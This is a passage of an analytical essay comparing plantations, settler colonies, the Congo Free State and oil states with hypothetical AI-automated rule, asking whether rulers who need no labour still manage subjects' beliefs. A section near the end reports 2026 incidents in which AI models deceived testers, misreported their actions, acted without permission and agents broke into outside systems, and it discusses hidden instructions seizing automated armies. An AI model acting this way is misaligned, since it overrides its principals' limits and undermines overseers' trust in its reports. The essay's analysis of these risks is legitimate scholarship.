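| Anderson | no more than 2,000 | under 2% |
| Cook | 4,300 | 4% |
| Secretary of State | 4,500 | 4% |
| Madley | 9,492 to 16,094 | 8 to 13% |

Even on Madley's figures, most of the population decline came from disease, hunger, low birth rates and other causes. Settlers still bore much of the responsibility, because people who had lost their food supply or were fleeing militias were more likely to fall ill, and families that settlers had broken up had fewer children.

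### Queensland

Graziers who moved into Queensland from the 1840s wanted grass and water for their sheep and cattle. Jonathan Richards's *Queensland Frontier Wars* calls the Native Police the government's main instrument of policy towards Aboriginal people from 1860 to about 1900. White officers led small mounted detachments of Aboriginal troopers against people who had resisted the settlers, and often against others who had not.

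The force usually recruited troopers far from where they would serve, much as the rubber companies did with their sentries. The Conversation's *Our mapping project shows how extensive frontier violence was in Queensland* reports that more than 1,000 Aboriginal men served. Some joined under threat or to shorten a prison sentence, and others because they had few ways to make a living. At times more men deserted than joined, and officers killed some deserters. Queensland's government had little use for most Aboriginal people's labour, but it depended on these men as enforcers.

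The government tried to hide the killings from critics in the colony's towns and in London. After a detachment killed several people near Rockhampton in the 1860s, senior officers decided that its commander had been right to "disperse" the group but regretted that his men had not done it "quietly". In 1872 the politician Arthur Palmer denied that the government had ever had a policy of extermination and called its policy "repression". A commission set up to improve Aboriginal people's condition concluded in 1875 that the frontier could not be held without an armed force.

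Evans and Ørsted–Jensen (2014), in *I Cannot Say the Numbers that Were Killed*, estimated the deaths from the number of police camps, how long each lasted, how often patrols went out, and surviving records of clashes and bodies. In simplified form, the method is

deaths = camps × years per camp × patrols per year × clashes per patrol × deaths per clash.

Evans and Orsted-Jensen estimated that the Native Police killed about 41,000 people between 1859 and 1897. When they added killings by settlers and covered a longer period, their estimate rose to about 65,180. Their method multiplies several uncertain numbers, so an error in any of them carries through to the total. For example, they assumed that a camp lasted seven years on average, but The Conversation reports later research that found an average of 13 years, which could raise the police figure to more than 60,000. Richards thinks nobody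 will ever know the total, since settlers did much of the killing and kept few records. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reports that the Aboriginal population fell by almost 90 percent in the decades after 1830, a figure that includes deaths from other causes.

Queensland's cattle stations employed some Aboriginal stockmen and servants, often for little more than food and clothing, and in 1873 the government asked a commission to look into "the utilization of their labor". An 1897 law gave officials control over where Aboriginal people lived and worked and whom they married. But sugar planters met most of their early need for field workers by bringing in about 62,000 Pacific Islanders between 1863 and 1904. As in Georgia, a demand for labour gave the original inhabitants little protection when employers could find workers elsewhere.

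### Exploiting people and removing them

One way to distinguish rulers' motives is to ask what each would have lost if his subjects had disappeared overnight. A Jamaican planter would have been ruined and the rubber company ABIR would have had no rubber, because both depended on their subjects' labour. A Queensland grazier would have lost a few stockmen but gained the use of a river, so he stood to benefit if most of the people on his land left.

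This difference in motive does not reliably predict how many people died. The Congo Free State needed rubber gatherers and Jamaican planters needed cane cutters, yet people died in great numbers under both. Wolfe's claim that owners, who valued enslaved people as property, destroyed them only in extreme circumstances is true at most of deliberate killing.

Wolfe could answer that his argument is about the survival of societies, and that a planter who works one man to death still wants another to replace him. Read that way, the argument fits most of the evidence. But maintaining a workforce falls well short of preserving a people. Jamaican planters replaced the workers who died with captives from other societies, and Leutwein wanted to keep the Herero as workers but not as a nation.

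The three settler cases also show how quickly a government's aims could change. Trotha, who did not have to run farms or railways, tried to kill or expel people whom Bülow soon wanted as workers. In California, some settlers killed Indigenous people while others bought their labour. Queensland's government tightened its control over Aboriginal workers after the graziers had taken most of the land. The rule that colonists remove people when they want land and keep them when they want labour works best for one group of colonists at one time.

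### Treaties, missions and schools

Settler governments made treaties with Indigenous people, paid for missions and sent children to boarding schools, even though they did not need Indigenous labour. These efforts to change what Indigenous people believed count against the idea that rulers persuade only people whose work they need.

Treaties often reflected Indigenous military strength, since colonisers had more need to persuade people who could cause them trouble. Wolfe points out that Indian nations in North America could side with one European power against another, so Europeans had to bargain with them. In Australia, where Britain had no serious European rival, it recognised no Aboriginal right to the land.

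Some treaties also served to justify colonial claims to other governments. The Herero repudiated their first protection treaties with Germany almost at once, but Gewald notes that the documents still gave Germany a legal case for staying. In California, federal commissioners signed 18 treaties in 1851 and 1852 that promised reservations in exchange for land. The Senate refused to ratify them and kept them secret until 1905. A government that could break its promises so easily had reason to make them even if they kept people quiet for only a year or two.

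Boarding schools are more surprising, because in the United States they expanded after most armed resistance had ended. Richard Pratt, an army captain, founded the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania in 1879. In 1892 he summed up its purpose as "Kill the Indian in him and save the man". The schools cut children's hair, punished them for speaking their own languages and taught them Christianity.

Land was one motive. The Dawes Act of 1887 began to divide tribal land into private plots, which their owners could eventually sell. Individuals in debt often had to sell land that a tribe might have refused to sell. According to Wolfe, Indian-held land fell from 155 million acres to 52 million in the half-century after 1881. Schools that taught children to see themselves as individuals rather than members of a nation served the same policy. In an interview in The Pinky Show's *What is settler colonialism*,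 Wolfe called assimilation a way of getting rid of Indigenous people by turning them into settlers.

Schools were also cheaper than war. The historian David Wallace Adams cites a calculation by Carl Schurz, a former Secretary of the Interior, that killing one Indian in warfare cost nearly a million dollars, while eight years of schooling for one child cost $1,200. Schurz wanted to win support for schools, so his estimate of the cost of war may be too high.

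Many reformers also sincerely thought they were saving children from poverty and extinction, and some worried that the disappearance of the Indians would disgrace the country. In Queensland, missionaries and church leaders pressed the government to end the killing, and the law of 1897 then let officials move people to missions and reserves. Preaching to the enslaved in the US South had similar motives, since both campaigns responded to white people's consciences and to their critics.

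Labour was a smaller motive, but it still mattered. Carlisle sent many pupils to live with white families and work on their farms or in their kitchens, and Queensland's officials sent people from missions to cattle stations. The schools are therefore an imperfect example of persuasion by rulers who had no interest in people's labour.

Teachers wanted pupils to respect the government as legitimate, and also to stop thinking of themselves as Cherokee or Sioux, because a people that no longer existed could not claim land. They had limited success. In her study of the Chilocco school in Oklahoma, the historian K. Tsianina Lomawaima found that pupils from different nations formed friendships and a shared Indian identity that the school had not intended.

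A government can therefore keep trying to shape people's beliefs, and even try harder, when it has already defeated them and hardly needs their labour. This counts against the claim that rulers persuade people only to get their cooperation in work. But a ruler who already held all the land and answered to no reformers would lack two of the motives behind these schools.

### When the ruler wants neither land nor labour

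In all three settler cases, the settlers competed with the inhabitants for land, which gave them a strong reason to remove people whether or not they also wanted workers. The violence is therefore not evidence of what rulers do to people merely because they have no use for their labour, and a ruler might want neither the land nor the labour of the people under him.

The far north of German South West Africa is a partial comparison. Germany kept settlers out of the Ovambo kingdoms and recruited men there for mines and railways. It did not try to expel the inhabitants, which is what Wolfe's argument would lead us to expect where colonists want workers but not land. But the kingdoms were also well armed and hard to reach, so Germany may simply have been avoiding a war it could not easily win.

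Colonial governments had usually hardly begun to govern the people whose land and labour nobody wanted. In 1964 some Martu families in Western Australia still lived by hunting and gathering, with little or no contact with white people. Officials had no use for their part of the desert and had left them alone. That year, rocket tests threatened to drop debris there, and the government sent patrol officers to find the families and move them. The Martu could survive the earlier neglect because they got their own food and water from the desert, but people who had no land of their own and depended on a ruler for food could not.

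## Where the comparison with AI-automated rule holds and where it breaks

Unlike the Martu, most people in an industrial country buy their food with wages. A ruler whose machines had taken their jobs would not need their labour and would also control much of what they needed to survive. Jamaican planters also controlled what enslaved people ate, but depended on their labour. Queensland's graziers wanted Aboriginal people's land and did not need most of them as workers.

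Plantations and the Congo Free State may still be partial precedents. The argument that they are had four lines:

1. Rulers manage beliefs because they need cooperation.
2. Slave plantations and the Congo Free State needed little willing cooperation and persuaded little.
3. Automation would remove the need for cooperation.
4. So automated rulers would persuade little.

### The evidence from plantations and rubber districts

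Line 2 holds for the people at the bottom. Jamaican planters and Congo rubber companies made almost no effort to convince cane cutters and rubber gatherers that they had a right to rule, but they worked hard to make them fear punishment, by putting heads on poles and taking wives hostage. If the precedent carried over perfectly, an automated ruler would not try to persuade his subjects that he had a right to rule, but would still care whether they feared him.

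Both regimes also depended on other people's goodwill. Jamaica's planters funded relief for poor whites, Free State recruiters promised soldiers wages and travel, and Leopold bought favourable publicity in Europe.

The causal claim in line 2 is much weaker. Slaveholders in the US South also relied on the whip, yet many supported preaching to the enslaved. The Free State was short of money and wanted revenue at once, and some Jamaican planters hoped to sell up and go home. An automated ruler might be rich and expect to rule for decades, and then he would have neither reason to neglect persuasion.

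### Oil states

Kulveit and colleagues use a different precedent, the rentier state, which is funded mainly by outside income such as oil sales. Such a state taxes its citizens little, so they take less part in politics, and it can spend this income on keeping the army and the social elite loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if governments come to be funded mainly by taxes from AI.

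Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, make the same comparison. They also give a formula, from the economists Korinek and Lockwood, for the most that a government could raise by taxing wages, as a share of GDP:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε* × (1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable wages shrink as the tax rises. In the United States labour receives about 60 percent of income, so *α* is about 0.4. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 0.6/1.3, or 46 percent of GDP. If machines raised *α* to 0.9, the limit would fall to 0.1/1.05, or about 10 percent. The government would then lose much less if its citizens stopped working.

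Irwin and colleagues also claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on public jobs, free health care and cheap fuel for citizens. Oil income allows a government to neglect its citizens, but many governments with oil have chosen to spend money on winning their citizens' support.

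Saudi Arabia also kept persuading its citizens, though it hardly taxed them. When protests spread through the Arab world in 2011, King Abdullah needed no extra work from his citizens, but he did need them not to join in. He promised about $130 billion in new spending, much of it on housing, jobs and pay. Some of the money went to religious institutions, and the country's senior clerics declared that demonstrations were against Islam.

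Equatorial Guinea's government spent far less on its people, most of whom stayed poor after oil production rose sharply in the 1990s. Even there, a state radio programme said in 2003 that President Teodoro Obiang was in permanent contact with God and could kill without answering to anyone. The broadcast encouraged belief in both his legitimacy and the threat.

In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, yet the governments aim much more of their persuasion at citizens. If rulers persuaded people mainly to get work out of them, we would expect them to focus on the foreigners. Migrants come for wages, and a government can deport those who cause trouble. It can't easily deport citizens, who might also claim a share of power. Line 1 therefore fits the Gulf only if "cooperation" includes staying quiet. On that reading,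 an automated ruler would still need cooperation as long as he feared a revolt.

The oil state is a better precedent than the plantation for how rulers treat people whose labour they don't need. Its subjects are mostly citizens, and its income does not depend on their work. But its police and soldiers are human, so it resembles a regime that has automated production but not enforcement.

### What automation would have to replace

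Governments depend heavily on everyday cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even collecting taxes and keeping order rely on most people complying voluntarily. Officials use judgement when they apply the law, and a government has to be careful about harming the population its soldiers come from. AI could weaken all these limits on government at once.

Kulveit and colleagues also claim that past systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. But planters in Jamaica kept slavery going for more than a century by replacing the enslaved people who died, which suggests that this limit was weak.

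*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) concentrates on enforcers. Today even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and they can abandon or overthrow him. If he had completely loyal drones and robots, he would no longer need those supporters, whereas Hume's sultan still needed his Mamluks.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a single large aircraft hangar could hold a deadly drone the size of a large beetle for every person on Earth. They allow 16 cubic centimetres for each drone, but the dimensions they give, 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres, make 32. Ten billion drones would therefore fill about 320,000 cubic metres, and the hangar holds about 260,000. The mistake hardly matters, because a second hangar would hold the rest. A ruler with a drone for everybody would not depend on his subjects' doubts about one another, as the ruler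 in the earlier example did when he could punish only ten of his 200 subjects. He would still want people to know about the drones if he hoped to avoid using them.

Rulers have replaced their enforcers before. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) mentions the samurai, who lost their place in Japanese society when conscripts with modern rifles could beat them. But Japan's government then depended on the conscripts. In August 1878 artillerymen of the Imperial Guard mutinied, partly over pay, and in 1882 the emperor issued a rescript telling soldiers and sailors that loyalty was their essential duty. Machines would end this dependence only if they needed neither pay nor persuasion and nobody else could take control of them.

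As of late 2026, no government is close to automating most work or most enforcement. Irwin and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether AI will cause mass unemployment. They cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's effect on world GDP range from 1 to 45 percent. They also cite research that they say found a 16 percent rise in unemployment among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI and no change among experienced workers. But that research appears to have measured a fall in employment relative to less exposed workers, so it doesn't show that unemployment rose by that much.

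AI has gone furthest with work that people do on computers. Carvalho stresses that it automates cognitive tasks, whereas the industrial revolution automated manual ones. Rulers would still need people to build, dig, repair and harvest after machines had taken over much office work. These jobs are closer to the ones for which Fenoaltea thought pain was effective. People who had lost office jobs would also have worse alternatives, which in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model leads employers to use more force. Employers could instead use less force if so many people wanted the remaining work that it lost much of its value. But where the law allowed coercion, a half-automated regime might resemble a plantation more than a fully automated one would.

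The most automated part of enforcement is finding people. Carvalho cites research showing that local governments in China buy facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases help suppress it. China also exports such technology, especially to autocracies and weak democracies. Police officers still have to arrest the people the cameras identify, and they can refuse, so line 3 is a claim about technology that does not yet exist.

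### Do machine enforcers obey?

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Veitch (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states rely on threats, but an AI agent has no body to imprison and does not fear punishment. It also can't feel loyalty to a party or nation, and it may copy itself or move across borders. Governments that base their legitimacy on economic growth would also face more and more citizens whom AI had made redundant.

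Veitch is right that a ruler can't deter a machine the way he deters a sentry. The inequality *p* × *s* > *g* applies only to someone who minds the punishment, *s*. But the ruler may not need deterrence if he can build the machine to obey or switch it off when it doesn't. The machine's lack of loyalty could even help him, since a crowd could not win its sympathy. Veitch's argument also depends on AI agents becoming so independent that states can't control them. He supports this with legal theory but offers little evidence from actual cases.

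In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, the model showed more deception in testing than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe.

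Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes other incidents from the same year. Hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents, assigned to complete a cybersecurity test, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. The Australian government and the United Nations discovered that OpenAI's agents had also gained access to their websites, by similar but less extensive methods. Another agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models.

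The soldiers at Luluabourg turned on their officers, whereas OpenAI's agents went beyond their limits while working on tasks that people had given them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from being lazy when it met obstacles. A ruler would face the same trade-off. A police drone that waited for permission at every obstacle would let rebels escape, but a more persistent one might attack a crowd that he had only told it to watch.

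Congo Free State officers demanded a severed hand for every cartridge used because they could not trust their soldiers to account for ammunition honestly. A ruler whose machines gave inaccurate reports would have the same problem. He would need people to check the reports, and would then depend on those people.

Enforcers who go beyond their orders may also punish people who have obeyed. In the condition (*p* − *c*) × *s* > *g*, *c* is the chance of this happening, and a higher *c* weakens the threat. But better surveillance could make up for it. If *p* is 0.95, *s* is 100 and *g* is 50, the threat still deters as long as *c* is below 0.45. Machines could therefore make many mistakes without making disobedience worthwhile, though the mistakes would also give people more reason to hate the ruler.

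Copies of the same software may all fail at once. If each of 150 soldiers independently has a one in ten chance of refusing an order, the chance that 75 or more refuse is practically zero. If 150 drones run the same program, and there is a one in ten chance that it contains a flaw that makes them ignore the order, the chance that all 150 ignore it is also one in ten. Real soldiers do influence one another, which is how mutinies start, and a ruler could reduce the risk by using software from several suppliers, much as the Force Publique mixed ethnic groups. But turning soldiers against a ruler requires winning over many of them, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an insider or a foreign hacker could take over an automated army with a hidden instruction.

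These incidents are limited evidence about how an automated police force would behave. Many of them involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company found Astra's faults before the public could use it. A ruler could test his machines too, and might accept one that failed OpenAI's tests if it usually obeyed him. Still, machine enforcers may not always do as they are told. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI officials would not form independent power bases "if successfully controlled", and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that there is no widely agreed solution to controlling advanced AI.

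### Subjects who begin as citizens

Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst effects of AI is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He means the collapse of people's abilities more than rule by terror. Colonial governments took land and children and attacked rituals, hunting and political institutions, until many communities could neither keep up their old way of life nor join the new one.

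Carvalho thinks AI could start a similar decline. If an AI system beats 85 percent of entrants in coding competitions, students have less reason to learn to code. The next group of students will then be less skilled, so the same system may beat 95 percent of them without improving. People who lost their skills would also lose much of what a ruler might need from them. He presents this decline as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

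The comparison with slave and settler regimes is weaker for how AI-automated rule would begin. Planters bought captives who arrived in chains and often shared no language with their buyers, and settlers took land from people who had no vote in the settlers' governments. Many people whom AI might make redundant already have votes, courts and unions, and can reach millions of others by phone. A ruler would have to take power from people used to having some. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that elections could continue while mattering less and less. If so, the ruler would have a strong reason to persuade people that nothing important had changed.

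Under AI-automated rule, ordinary people might be closer to the position of the South's poor whites than to that of the enslaved. Carvalho describes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's hope for a "Digital Athens", in which machines do the work slaves did in Athens and people are free to pursue higher things. Slaves did much of the work in the American South too, and Merritt found that this left many poor whites without jobs or decent wages. Slaveholders cared what poor whites thought partly because these men could vote, fight, and trade with slaves or help them escape. A ruler who relied on machines would not have to worry about citizens helping his workforce escape, but he might well worry about how they voted until he had made elections meaningless.

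### Surveillance, flight and foreign suppliers

Jamaican planters sometimes learned of a revolt only when it began. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI could let a state predict unrest and stop it in advance, in which case the state would have less need to frighten people. But when plotters are rare, even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose 1,000 of a ruler's 10 million subjects are plotting against him, and a system flags 99 percent of the plotters but also 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. A planter who locked up a hundred workers for every rebel would soon have gone bankrupt. A ruler who needed nobody's work would not face that loss, although he would make enemies of the prisoners' families.

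Planters wanted enslaved people to believe that escape was hopeless because they lost the labour of anyone who fled. A ruler whose machines did the work might be glad to see people leave, unless they were engineers he needed or rebels who could organise abroad. Better surveillance would make it harder to hide, but he would have less reason to search for most people who fled.

Jamaica sold its sugar in Britain and relied on British troops, while the Free State sold rubber abroad and needed other governments to recognise it. An automated ruler might depend just as heavily on foreign chips, spare parts and software. Carvalho expects many countries to depend on American AI companies, which could refuse to serve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. If foreign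 suppliers cared how the ruler treated his subjects, he would have to care what those subjects told them, as Leopold did when African witnesses testified about his agents. If the suppliers didn't care, or if the ruler could make everything he needed, his subjects would lose that leverage.

The table compares the older regimes with a fully automated one. The last column gives automation's likely effect on how much subjects' beliefs matter to the ruler.

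| Feature | Plantations and the Free State | AI-automated rule | How much subjects' beliefs matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for labour | High | Very low | Less: he doesn't need them to fear punishment in order to work |
| Human enforcers | Soldiers, sentries, patrols and overseers | A few people who run and check machines | Unpredictable: less if the machines obey, more if he has to recruit people again |
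| Knowledge of subjects' plans | Poor, and often from informers | Possibly very good | Less, if he can stop people before they act |
| Chances of flight | Better near forests, mountains or borders | Poor, but he may not mind if people leave | Less, except for people he needs or fears |
| Outside markets and arms | Heavy reliance | Chips, parts and software, unless he can make them | Unpredictable: it depends on whether suppliers care about his subjects |
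| How subjects begin | Mostly as captives or conquered people | Often as citizens with rights and organisations | More, at least until he has taken their rights away |

The entries in the last column depend on one another. If the ruler's machines proved unreliable, he would need human police and workers again, and in most rows his subjects' beliefs would matter about as much as they did before. The table also assumes that automation is complete, but the ruler would need human soldiers and officials in the years before that.

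### Having no need to persuade and having no reason to

A ruler who can stay in power without persuasion may still use it if he gains enough to make it worthwhile. Automated rulers would therefore persuade little, as stated in line 4, only if they neither needed persuasion to stay in power nor gained enough from it to make it worthwhile.

Suppose machines keep a ruler's chance of losing power in a revolt down to 0.2 percent a year, and that his position is worth $1 trillion to him. He is very safe. But a campaign that halved the risk would still be worth

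0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

If a persuasion campaign cost $10 for each of the ruler's 10 million subjects, or $100 million, he would pay for it, and would stop only if the risk without it fell below 0.02 percent. If AI then cut the cost to 10 cents a subject, or $1 million, he would keep paying unless the risk was below 0.0002 percent. He could therefore become up to a thousand times safer and still have a reason to persuade. The figures are invented, but they show why a ruler may keep using cheap persuasion long after he has stopped depending on it.

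The ruler might have other reasons too, such as keeping his engineers loyal, impressing foreign governments or thinking well of himself. Southern slaveholders supported sermons partly to answer their critics and satisfy their own consciences, and a ruler with no critics left could still want to satisfy his conscience.

None of the writers on AI discussed here expects rulers to stop managing people's beliefs when they stop needing workers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture. Carvalho expects the rich and powerful to invest in persuasion while using surveillance to suppress dissent. Veitch thinks governments would keep inventing enemies and punishing them as scapegoats. These writers do not support line 4, though they could all be wrong, since nobody has observed a regime that doesn't need workers.

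A ruler would not need to persuade his subjects if he got rid of them, as settlers often tried to do with people whose land they wanted. Carvalho's darkest scenario ends with machines serving a tiny elite after the rest of humanity has gone. A ruler who already held all the land might have less reason than a settler to go that far. But he might decide that feeding people who did no work was a waste, and he could then let them starve without persuading them of anything.

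The best argument for expecting a ruler not to persuade his subjects is that persuasion is risky. Samuel Sharpe organised his strike through religious meetings, and enslaved people in the US South treated their owners' favours as rights. A ruler who told his subjects that he governed for their good would give them a standard by which to judge him. If he were already almost perfectly safe, he might prefer to say nothing. He could also distract them with the virtual worlds Carvalho describes, which would be tailored to each person and keep people occupied and apart. Planters had no such way to manage belief, and a ruler could use it without claiming any right to rule.
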